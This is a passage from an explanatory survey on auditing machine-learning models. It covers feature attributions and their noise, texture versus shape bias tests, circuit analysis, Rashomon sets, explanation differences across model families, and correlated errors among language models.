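The last two rules get identical scores for a red circle but give opposite answers for a blue one. Shapley values show how much credit each feature gets, but not how the model combines the features.

### Heatmaps and masking

For images, software usually scores each pixel or patch and displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. Masking is one simple way to get the scores. The auditor covers one patch at a time, for example with a grey square, and records how far the model's confidence in its answer falls.

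A heatmap could expose the model that identifies ducks by the water behind them, because the duck and the water are in different places. It is much less useful when two cues are in the same place. Covering the red circle removes both its colour and its shape, so the output could change in the same way whether the model uses colour or shape. Similarly, a bright patch over the duck's body is consistent with a model that uses the outline, the plumage or the colour.

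A grey square used to cover part of an image may be unlike anything in the training data. If the model's confidence falls, the model may have been using the covered part, or the square itself may have caused the drop.

### How much of an explanation is noise?

Computing exact Shapley values for a table with *d* features requires 2^(*d*−1) sets of features for each feature, or 32,768 sets when *d* is 16. SHAP therefore uses a sample of these sets, so two runs on the same model and input can give different explanations. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a credit model that refuses Alice a loan. In one run, the three most important features were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

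To see where such differences come from, Hwang and colleagues used two seeds. One controls the training of the model, and the other controls which background rows the explainer draws. They varied one while holding the other fixed, on four datasets, with five runs each and 100 background rows. On the two small datasets, with fewer than 1,000 rows each, retraining the model generally changed the explanation more than rerunning the explainer did. On the two large ones, with about 45,000 rows each, the explainer was the greater source of disagreement. (The explainer seed did not control every random step inside SHAP, so the researchers don't attribute all of this noise to the background rows.)

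They then counted how often two runs disagreed about the top three features by more than a reference level, which they took from deliberately perturbed rankings. For a transformer built for tables, this happened in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. The worst case was a large credit dataset, where even the most important feature differed in 43% of comparisons. On the small datasets, the top feature was the same about 96% of the time. When they used a measure based on the sizes of the scores rather than their order, almost no comparisons exceeded that measure's own reference level, so someone who checked only that measure would have thought the explanations were stable.

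A stable explanation can still be inaccurate. Replacing the background with a few cluster averages made the runs agree much more. But for a decision tree on the same credit data, 89% of the resulting explanations differed from one based on the full background by more than the reference level, compared with 6% when randomly drawn rows served as the background.

An auditor who wants to compare two models by their attributions should first run the explainer several times on each. If the attributions differ as much between runs on the same model as they do between the two models, the comparison gives no evidence that the models use different features.

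### Texture or shape?

Attributions work with any input the auditor supplies. Researchers can also build inputs to answer a particular question. The best-known question is whether image classifiers recognise an object by its shape or by its texture (a repeating surface pattern such as fur).

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and four convolutional networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture point to different answers. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. People and networks sorted the images into 16 everyday categories. Among the answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1%, and the other three networks between 17% and 43%. Many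 researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

#### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and they suppressed shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

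| | Outline broken up | Local shape broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

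The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without texture but only 28% of it without local shape. Newer designs such as ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, depended on local shape much less, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came close to people. Architecture doesn't account for all of the improvement, since better training alone raised ResNet-50's figure to 62%, while EfficientNet, also a newer design, kept only 24%.

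Both results can be true of one network. A model could classify every cue-conflict image by its texture, yet lose no accuracy when texture is smoothed away, because it can use shape instead. Cue conflict measures which cue the model follows when cues disagree, and suppression measures how much accuracy depends on a cue when the others remain. Suppressing one cue at a time can therefore make a model seem not to use a cue for which it has a good substitute.

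#### Is the cue-conflict test sound?

Burgert and colleagues also object to how the cue-conflict images were made. The elephant skin includes colour and bits of local shape, and it covers the background as well as the cat, so texture takes up more of the image than shape does. Participants answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add that many of the images are hard to recognise. When they asked people to name the texture, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They also criticise the score, which is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. A model that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one with rates of 80% and 20%.

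Restricting the possible answers also affects the score. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks output any of their labels, the answers matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When only the test's own categories were allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Based on those averages, the restriction raised shape's share of the answers that matched either cue from 16% to 40%, with the same networks and images.

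Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses separate pictures for each cue, with ten categories that people recognise by shape and ten that they recognise by texture. It scores how high the correct label comes in the model's full ranking. An ordinary ResNet-50 was almost evenly balanced on this test, with a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But because no picture contains a conflict, the new test measures how well a model can use each cue alone, and its shape and texture scores come from different kinds of object. Kim and colleagues also validated the test partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, which is weaker support than correctly predicting behaviour on new images would be.

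The older test has that kind of support. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. It also did better than the ordinary network on almost every type of image distortion they tried, except blurring, although it had trained on none of them.

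They also anticipated some objections. They used only source pictures that all four networks classified correctly. They chose style transfer because silhouettes and line drawings look so unlike photographs that a network might fail on them for that reason alone. When they told people to ignore shape and choose the texture, people still mostly chose the shape, so people's preference did not come only from how they understood the task. In another control, they cut the texture to the object's outline and left the background white. This weakened the networks' texture bias, which suggests that background texture accounts for some, but not all, of the original result.

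#### Equal damage

Suppression has a weakness of its own. If shuffling ruins an image and smoothing barely changes it, a model will lose more accuracy from the shuffling whichever cue it relies on. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare alterations that do equal damage. They described each image with a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

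1 − *J*altered / *J*original,

which is zero if the categories remain as easy to separate as before. They blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, each at many strengths. Where the damage was similar, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping, which points back to texture.

Besides matching the damage, Jiang and colleagues used a different blur and replaced the shuffled grid with smooth warping. At the one pair of settings that they report without matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blurring and 72% under warping. So the new alterations probably explain part of the reversal. The blur also removes some shape. Burgert and colleagues found that a blur of this type preserved 0.66 of the edge structure, compared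 with 0.80 for their own smoothing filter. Some of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore have depended on edges.

An auditor thus cannot meaningfully call a network "texture-biased" without naming the test. Which test to use depends on how the cue might fail in use. If the cue may point to the wrong answer, as colour did in the toy case, a conflict test is the closer match to that failure. If the cue may be missing, for example because a cheaper camera blurs fine detail, a suppression test is the closer match.

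### Looking inside the network

Tests on inputs and outputs do not show how a network gets from one to the other. In circuit analysis, researchers try to find this out by identifying a circuit, a subset of the network's neurons and connections that carries out the behaviour, and working out what each part computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this method leads to a single answer.

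An analyst can look for the circuit first, by removing parts of the network and keeping a subset that still gives the right outputs. The analyst then looks for a simple operation, such as "both inputs are on", that matches the activity of each remaining neuron. Alternatively, the analyst can start with a guess at the algorithm and look for neurons whose activity corresponds to its intermediate steps. To test the guess, the analyst changes a step in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the neurons, and checks whether both produce the same output. If the outputs match for every possible change, the algorithm passes the test perfectly.

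Méloux and colleagues applied both approaches to a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. It had learned XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had 536 valid interpretations on average.

Starting from the algorithm did no better. XOR can be computed as "at least one input is on, and not both" or as "the first is on without the second, or the second without the first". These two algorithms have different intermediate steps, yet both passed perfectly, and together they could be mapped onto the network's neurons in 159 ways.

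When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A perfect score on the usual criteria therefore does not establish that an explanation is the only one. Nobody can run an exhaustive search on a large language model, so these results don't show how severe the problem is there.

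Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter if the explanation is useful, for instance because it predicts how the network will respond to a change. But it matters a good deal to an auditor who compares models, because two analysts could find different circuits in two copies of the same network, and the auditor could not tell from the circuits that the networks were identical.

### What every good model has in common

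All these methods examine one model at a time. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) makes the same point about SHAP and similar scores, which measure a feature's importance to the specified model, not to others that predict equally well. An auditor may also want to know whether the task requires a cue or another model could do without it.

Fisher and colleagues answer this with model class reliance, the range over the whole Rashomon set of their reliance ratio (the error with a cue scrambled, divided by the original error):

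[ lowest reliance of any model in *R*(ε), highest reliance of any model in *R*(ε) ].

If the top of the range is close to 1, no good model relies much on the cue, and if the bottom is well above 1, every good model has to rely on it a lot.

In the toy case, if the class contains every rule that uses only shape and colour, and ε is zero, four rules reach the best possible accuracy of 90%. They are the same four as in the table of Shapley values.

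| Rule for answering "yes" | Error with colour scrambled | Reliance on colour | Error with shape scrambled | Reliance on shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Red | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Red and circle | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Red or circle | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The range for each cue runs from 1 to 5, so neither cue is necessary. The measure also works for groups of cues. If one gives each image both the shape and the colour of another image, the error of all four rules rises to 0.5, and the range for the pair runs from 5 to 5. Every good model therefore needs at least one of the two cues, which an auditor who looked only at the separate ranges would miss.

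The range can also help with a model that outsiders cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary model that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. They trained their own models to predict its published scores and calculated how much a good imitation could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and close substitutes for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of the good imitations relied on those variables as much as COMPAS did.

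Finding the range requires searching the whole Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues could do this for linear models and some more flexible regressions, but not for neural networks in general. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* lists later methods that find or approximate the set for other models, including decision trees, simple scoring systems and one special type of neural network. For most networks, auditors have to use the range in a sample of trained models, which may be narrower than the range across the whole set.

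When researchers can list many good models, the best one is often a poor guide to which features the others use. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. The two were similar (a rank correlation of at least 0.7) on only five datasets. The ranking from the best 100 trees was similar to the ranking from the best 10,000 on 17 datasets.

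The range also depends on which model classes are included. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares an ordinary Rashomon set with one that spans several model classes. The importance of a feature about prior offences was close to zero or one for most models in the ordinary set, but between 0.25 and 0.6 for many in the wider set. So a claim that every good model needs a cue, or that none does, holds only for the model classes searched.

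## Do model families with equal accuracy use different evidence?

Models from different families can reach similar accuracy with different evidence, but a difference between two models may not be due to family, since a different seed can also produce one. To attribute a difference to family, a study has to show that models from different families differ more than retrained models from one family do, at similar accuracy and with the same method of measurement, and few studies do all of this.

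### Six networks that predict human ratings

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained networks to predict how authentic an AI-generated image looks to people. They used 1,367 images, which a group of 25 people had rated for authenticity (whether the image looks natural or AI-generated) and, separately, for quality.

The study used six pretrained image networks, or backbones, and kept their internal numbers fixed. It added a head to each backbone, a small network trained to turn the backbone's description of an image into a rating. Each backbone got ten heads, trained with different seeds and different splits of the images into training and test sets. All six backbones are convolutional networks, so the study compares designs within one broad family. Five had learned from labelled images, while the sixth, Barlow Twins,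 had learned without labels by matching altered versions of the same picture.

The table gives average correlations over the ten runs. The human ratings are noisy, so even a perfect model would reach only about 0.82 in the first column.

| Backbone | Predictions and authenticity | Predictions and quality | Predictions and authenticity, with quality removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
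| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

People's ratings of authenticity and quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a model could predict authenticity fairly well by judging only quality. The last column tests for this with a partial correlation. One fits a straight line that predicts authenticity from quality and keeps the errors, does the same for the model's predictions, and then correlates the two sets of errors. With *A* for the authenticity rating, *P* for the model's prediction and *Q* for the quality rating, the result is

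*r*(*A*, *P* | *Q*) = [ *r*(*A*, *P*) − *r*(*A*, *Q*) × *r*(*P*, *Q*) ] / √[ (1 − *r*(*A*, *Q*)²) (1 − *r*(*P*, *Q*)²) ].

The product in the numerator is the correlation expected if the predictions and the authenticity ratings were related only through quality. It is 0.84 × 0.61 = 0.51 for VGG-16, close to the actual correlation of 0.54, and 0.50 for Barlow Twins, well below the actual 0.62. The partial correlation did not differ significantly from zero for either VGG network, but it did for the other four networks.

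VGG-16 and EfficientNetB3 are the clearest example. Their typical errors were similar (8.6 and 8.8 points on a 100-point scale), and VGG-16's predictions correlated slightly better with the authenticity ratings. But only EfficientNetB3's predictions contained information about authenticity that the quality ratings lacked. Someone choosing between them on accuracy would probably have picked VGG-16, which was in effect predicting quality.

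This is still a correlation, so it doesn't show which property of an image produced a prediction. The quality ratings are noisy too, so adjusting for them may not remove all the real differences in quality. A direct test would blur an image slightly, leave other signs of its origin alone, and record which models' predictions change.

#### Do the heatmaps agree?

Re Depaolini and Hasson also made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, LIME and masking. Grad-CAM combines the activity maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weighting each by its effect on the output. LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions.

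Grad-CAM heatmaps from different runs on the same backbone had an average correlation of 0.99 for four of the backbones, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. With LIME, the averages ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. Between backbones, agreement was low to moderate with Grad-CAM and low with LIME. With masking, it was close to zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

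The high agreement within each architecture is partly due to the experiment's design. All ten runs of an architecture share one frozen backbone, so Grad-CAM combines the same activity maps every time, and only the weights on those maps can change. As Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge, their result measures the stability of the head, not of the architecture. They compare the effect of replacing a head to that of replacing a whole network, which unsurprisingly changes the heatmaps more. Measuring how much the architecture matters would require retraining the backbones as well.

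The explanation methods also add uncertainty. Masking took about two hours per image for all 60 models, so the researchers did not repeat it within an architecture, and the expected agreement between two runs on one backbone is unknown. LIME's linear models captured only 44% to 60% of the variation in the networks' predictions.

Averaging the predictions of all 60 models raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best single backbone. The models therefore made partly different errors. But averaging also cancels differences between heads, and the study did not average 60 models on one backbone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from different backbones.

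### Same label, different ranking

Tree-based and linear models differ more fundamentally than two convolutional networks do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) uses 24 tabular datasets from fields such as medicine, credit and criminal justice to compare logistic regression, a linear model, with four models that combine many decision trees. The four are a random forest and three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

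Thackshanaramana kept the test cases for which all five models predicted the same class, about 68% of the total. For each case, the study ranked the features by their Shapley values in each model, then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical. The 9,351 cases and ten pairs of models gave 93,510 comparisons.

The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. Of the pairs that crossed families, 55.6% fell below 0.5. These pairs make up 40% of the comparisons, so they account for a little over 60% of the substantial disagreements. These figures imply that about 22% of pairs of tree-based models disagreed substantially.

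In one dataset, of COMPAS records, XGBoost gave the most weight to prior convictions (38%) and logistic regression gave the most to age (42%) for defendants whom both models rated as high-risk.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the model family determines the explanation, and offers a proof that the gap would persist no matter how much data the models had. The measured gap is large, but it doesn't establish that equally accurate families differ this much in the evidence they use.

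#### What does "the same prediction" mean?

Two models count as agreeing here if they predict the same class, even when one gives a defendant a 51% chance of reoffending and the other gives 99%. The Shapley values for a case add up to the model's score for that case minus its average score, so these two models would have different attributions even if they used the same features.

Two models from any families would have identical Shapley values if they gave the same score to the case and to every input that SHAP fills in. Thackshanaramana uses this property in a proof to argue that tree-based models come to agree with each other as data grows. So if the software treats both models alike, different Shapley values mean that the models behave differently on some of those inputs, which is a reason not to call them equivalent. The circle rule and the red rule differ in a similar way on a blue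 circle. An auditor can look for the difference by running both models on the filled-in inputs and comparing their scores.

#### Are the explanations on the same scale?

The explanation software may treat the two models differently. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression. Both methods compute Shapley values, but they can fill in absent features differently, and one can explain a probability *p* while the other explains its log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between explanations is informative only if they share such choices.

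The scale alone can change which feature ranks first. Suppose a logistic regression adds up log odds for savings and income, and an applicant's total is 7. The background consists of two other people. The first has the same income, but her savings contribute 4 less. The second's savings contribute 4 less and his income 6 less. On the log-odds scale, savings gets 4 and income gets 3, the average of 0 and 6. On the probability scale, savings gets 0.21 and income gets 0.29. The order changes because going from log odds of 3 to 7 raises the probability only from 95% to 99.9%, so the applicant's advantage in savings over the first person adds almost nothing to the probability.

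By default, the usual SHAP software explains log odds for boosted trees and probabilities for random forests. If Thackshanaramana kept the defaults, this could be one reason the random forest agreed less with the boosted trees (about 0.60) than the boosted trees did with each other (about 0.72). Thackshanaramana attributes the difference to the way a forest averages many separate trees, which may also be true.

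Using one explanation method for every model avoids part of this problem. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. LIME approximates every model with a linear one, which could hide real differences between families. But the gap would also shrink if much of the original gap came from SHAP.

#### The perfect score

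Thackshanaramana treats another experiment as the central result. On 20 datasets with fixed training and test sets, two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. The paper concludes that the whole difference comes from the model family.

A value of exactly 1.000 on every dataset suggests that the two XGBoost models were identical. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which don't randomly sample training rows or features, so changing the seed doesn't change the model. If so, the experiment compares a model with its own copy and doesn't measure how much two distinct tree-based models differ.

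A further comparison in the same paper is more useful, because it includes neural networks and several models per family.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
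| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Linear and tree-based models clearly agree less with models from other families than with models from their own. For neural networks, the other model's family makes little difference on average, since two neural networks disagree almost as much as a neural network and a tree-based model do. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that this result does not fit neatly into an explanation based on model families.

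#### Accuracy and ranking

The families were not equally accurate either. Logistic regression averaged 79.2%, and the tree-based models averaged between 81.8% and 82.7%. In the proof, the families use different evidence because trees can represent an interaction between features, such as an effect of education that depends on experience, and a linear model cannot. But where an interaction matters for the answer, trees should also be more accurate, so some of the difference in evidence probably reflects a difference in accuracy.

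A rank correlation also gives unimportant features as much weight as important ones. One of the datasets has 856 features, and small changes among hundreds of values near zero could rearrange most of the ranking. Thackshanaramana therefore also checked the top three features. At least one of the three differed in 76.8% of all pairs and in 87.6% of pairs from different families, which implies about 70% for pairs of tree-based models. Only 8.0% of all pairs shared none of their top three. The family seems to matter less for the features a person would read than the rank correlations suggest.

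#### Does the model respond to its top feature?

If two models depend on different features, changing those features should affect them differently. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this on datasets of house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models from six families on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the lowest.

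On house prices, all 16 models that qualified were boosted trees, so there was no second family of comparable accuracy. On wine quality, 16 forests and 11 boosted trees qualified. SHAP gave two models different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons. For those cases, the researchers shifted each of the two features and checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature. The check failed in 76% of cases on house prices and 66% on wine. Both models have to pass, so if each had an independent 50% chance of passing, the check would fail 75% of the time.

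They conclude that differences in explanation between good models are often artefacts of the explainer. That may be too strong, because a fixed shift in one feature measures something slightly different from a Shapley value, and correlated features complicate both. But their conclusion is a good reason not to treat a difference in attributions as a difference in evidence until an intervention confirms it. LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 wine models, and the researchers could not tell whether that feature really dominated or LIME had failed to detect the differences between models.

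### How much do models in one family differ?

Retraining a neural network can change its attributions in a recurring pattern. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained the same small network 200 times on each of five splits of the Adult Income data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each network, Bensmail averaged the Shapley values over cases near the decision boundary, then grouped the networks by these averages.

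The networks formed two clusters in all five splits. Networks in one cluster gave capital gains a strongly negative attribution, and those in the other gave it a weak one. The reported spread between clusters implies that the smaller one contained about 34% to 41% of the runs. Average accuracy was about 85% in every split, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points.

Bensmail also compared two networks, one from each cluster, on the same person. In this case, both gave the same label and a probability of 0.500, with a difference of 0.0001, but their attributions differed substantially for several features.

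On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, networks of the same kind formed only one cluster. So retraining doesn't always change the explanations, and an auditor can't tell from the architecture alone whether it will.

The two clusters may not be separate ways of doing the task. When Bensmail varied one setting of a logistic regression on the breast cancer data, the method again reported two clusters, even though the attributions changed gradually. The cosine similarities reported for the income networks were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical proportions, which suggests that the networks differ more in how much weight they give each feature than in which features they use.

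#### Small and large versions

Developers often replace a large language model with a smaller one from the same family if the smaller one scores about as well. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, tested whether such models also rely on the same words. They fine-tuned Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for two classification tasks. Meta had trained the three models separately on the same text.

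Only one pair of models had nearly equal accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 89.1% at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0%. For each input, Rai and colleagues compared the three words with the highest attributions in each model. They divided the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, so one shared word gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. The average was 0.17 with LIME and 0.32 with SHAP. Inputs had about 25 words, and two random choices of three words from 25 would average about 0.08, so the overlap was above chance but low.

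These two models also had similar calibration, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy about equally well, so a developer who checked both accuracy and calibration would have found little difference between them. Closeness in accuracy did not predict overlap. The highest overlap in the Llama-2 comparison, 0.57 with SHAP, was between the 70-billion and 13-billion models on the other task, where their accuracies were almost three points apart.

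Part of the low overlap could be noise. Rai and colleagues ran their tests three times and got almost the same averages, but an average can stay the same while the explanations of individual inputs change. They did not report how much explanations overlap between two fine-tuning runs of the same model, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is due to size.

Whether two models appear to use the same evidence can also depend on the explainer. Rai and colleagues ran the paraphrase task on BERT models too. The overlap between the standard BERT and its smallest version was 0.51 with LIME and 0.08 with SHAP. An auditor using only one of these explainers would conclude either that the two models rely largely on the same words or that they share almost none.

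### Different circuits, same evidence?

Language models from different developers can also solve the same task with different internal components. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied this with 500 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle to", where the next word should be "Mary". Pythia 1B got 90.4% right and OLMo 1B got 87.8%. Both have about a billion parameters, but they differ in training text and design.

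Xu studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Xu switched off a group of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the prompts, then measured the change in accuracy. The table gives this change in percentage points.

| Heads switched off | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that attend to the previous word | −82 | +6 |
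| Five heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 |
| Five heads that attend to the correct name | +7 | −17 |

Pythia depends heavily on the heads that attend to the previous word, and OLMo doesn't need them. But the heads that attend to the repeated name matter about equally in both models. With the same number of random heads switched off in the same layers, Pythia lost only 4 points and OLMo 7. For the last row, switching off random heads lowered OLMo's score by about 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so the 17-point loss may not be specific to the heads Xu chose.

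Xu had only one trained copy of each model, so the difference could come from the pretraining seed instead of the design or the training text. In Xu's earlier work on a much smaller model, changing the pretraining seed changed which heads performed a simpler task.

Models with different circuits can still use the same input evidence. The correct name comes first in half the prompts and second in the other half, so a model cannot work out the answer from the order of the two names. It has to use which name is repeated. Both models ranked the correct name above the repeated one in at least 99.8% of prompts, so they probably used the same information in the sentence and processed it differently.

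A model could choose the name that appears only once, or it could choose a name other than the most recent one. Both rules give the right answer on every one of Xu's prompts. They would give different answers on "Mary said that Mary was tired, so John gave a bottle to", where the first rule gives John and the second gives Mary. To find out which rule a model follows, one has to change the words in the prompts, because switching off heads on the same prompts cannot settle it.

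In another of Xu's tasks, models could more easily reach the same accuracy from different evidence. The models had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any two-digit number above 32. Pythia and OLMo both scored 99.6%. Switching off the five heads that attended most strongly to the last two digits of the starting year lowered Pythia's score by 69 points and OLMo's by only one. OLMo may have other heads that read those digits, or it may not need the digits to answer correctly. The starting years ended in numbers from 02 to 88, so a model that always answered "99" would score 100%.

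Switching off those heads reduced OLMo's preference for later years over earlier ones by about two fifths, which is some evidence that OLMo uses the year. A more direct test would change only the starting year and check whether the numbers to which OLMo assigns high probability change with it.

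## Are strong language models becoming more alike?

The evidence on language models much stronger than Pythia and OLMo seems to conflict. These models often give different answers to the same question, but when they are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way.

Besides the 16% to 38% disagreement on MMLU-Pro, Yang and Wang found that models scoring above 60% disagreed on 17% to 32% of GPQA, a set of 448 expert-level science questions. Every model got the same prompts and always returned its most likely answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences.

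### When the choice of model changes a study's result

Researchers now use language models to label large collections of text and then analyze the labels statistically. Yang and Wang simulated 10,000 hospital patients, half of whom received a new antibiotic. An annotator reads each patient's notes and records whether they mention a harmful side effect. The antibiotic's true effect is 1.0 on the log-odds scale.

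| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The simulation's settings imply that about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have the side effect. The second annotator lowers the recorded rate among treated patients to about 37%, so the drug looks safer than it is. The third lowers the recorded rate among untreated patients to about 21%, which makes the drug look more dangerous than it is. The least accurate annotator comes closest to the truth because its errors are unrelated to the treatment.

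Yang and Wang then reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils. Human graders' scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. Eight language models graded the same essays by the same rubric, and their scores gave estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. Models that agreed more with the human graders did not always give closer estimates. The scores from gpt-oss-120B correlated most strongly with the human scores (0.73), but Gemma-3-27B, with a correlation of 0.65, gave the estimate nearest to 0.44.

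All eight models' estimates were below the human estimate, so averaging them would still have given a lower figure. If the human grades are right, the models all erred in the same direction, though by different amounts.

The other reanalysis used a study that found Russian state television mentions Russian officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Human coders had found a difference of about 0.24 in the probability of a mention. Some of the eight models reproduced this difference, but Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B gave one with the opposite sign. Gemma-3-27B and gpt-oss-120B, whose estimates had opposite signs, disagreed on half of the news items.

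The eight models ranged from 7 billion to over 100 billion parameters, and Yang and Wang did not match them for accuracy on these tasks. The reanalyses therefore show that the choice of model can change a finding, but only the simulation shows that this can happen when accuracy is equal.

### Measuring shared mistakes

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced a similarity measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It extends the chance baseline that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare networks and people. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, not just its top choice.

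Suppose we draw an answer from each model according to its probabilities. The chance that the two answers match is the sum, over the options, of the first model's probability times the second's. The observed agreement, *A*obs, is the average of this chance over all questions.

The agreement expected by chance comes from two imaginary models that are as accurate as the real ones but otherwise unrelated. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the real models give to the right answer, then

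*A*chance = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × *w*,

where *w* is the probability that two random wrong answers match. With five options there are four wrong answers, so *w* is 1/4. The measure is then

CAPA = (*A*obs − *A*chance) / (1 − *A*chance).

It is 0 if the models agree as often as unrelated models with the same accuracies would, 1 if they always agree, and negative if they agree less often than expected by chance.

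Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA on both MMLU-Pro and Big Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. For 349 models on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, this averaged 42%, compared with 13% if wrong answers were chosen at random. For 71 models on another leaderboard, it was 60%, compared with 33% at random.

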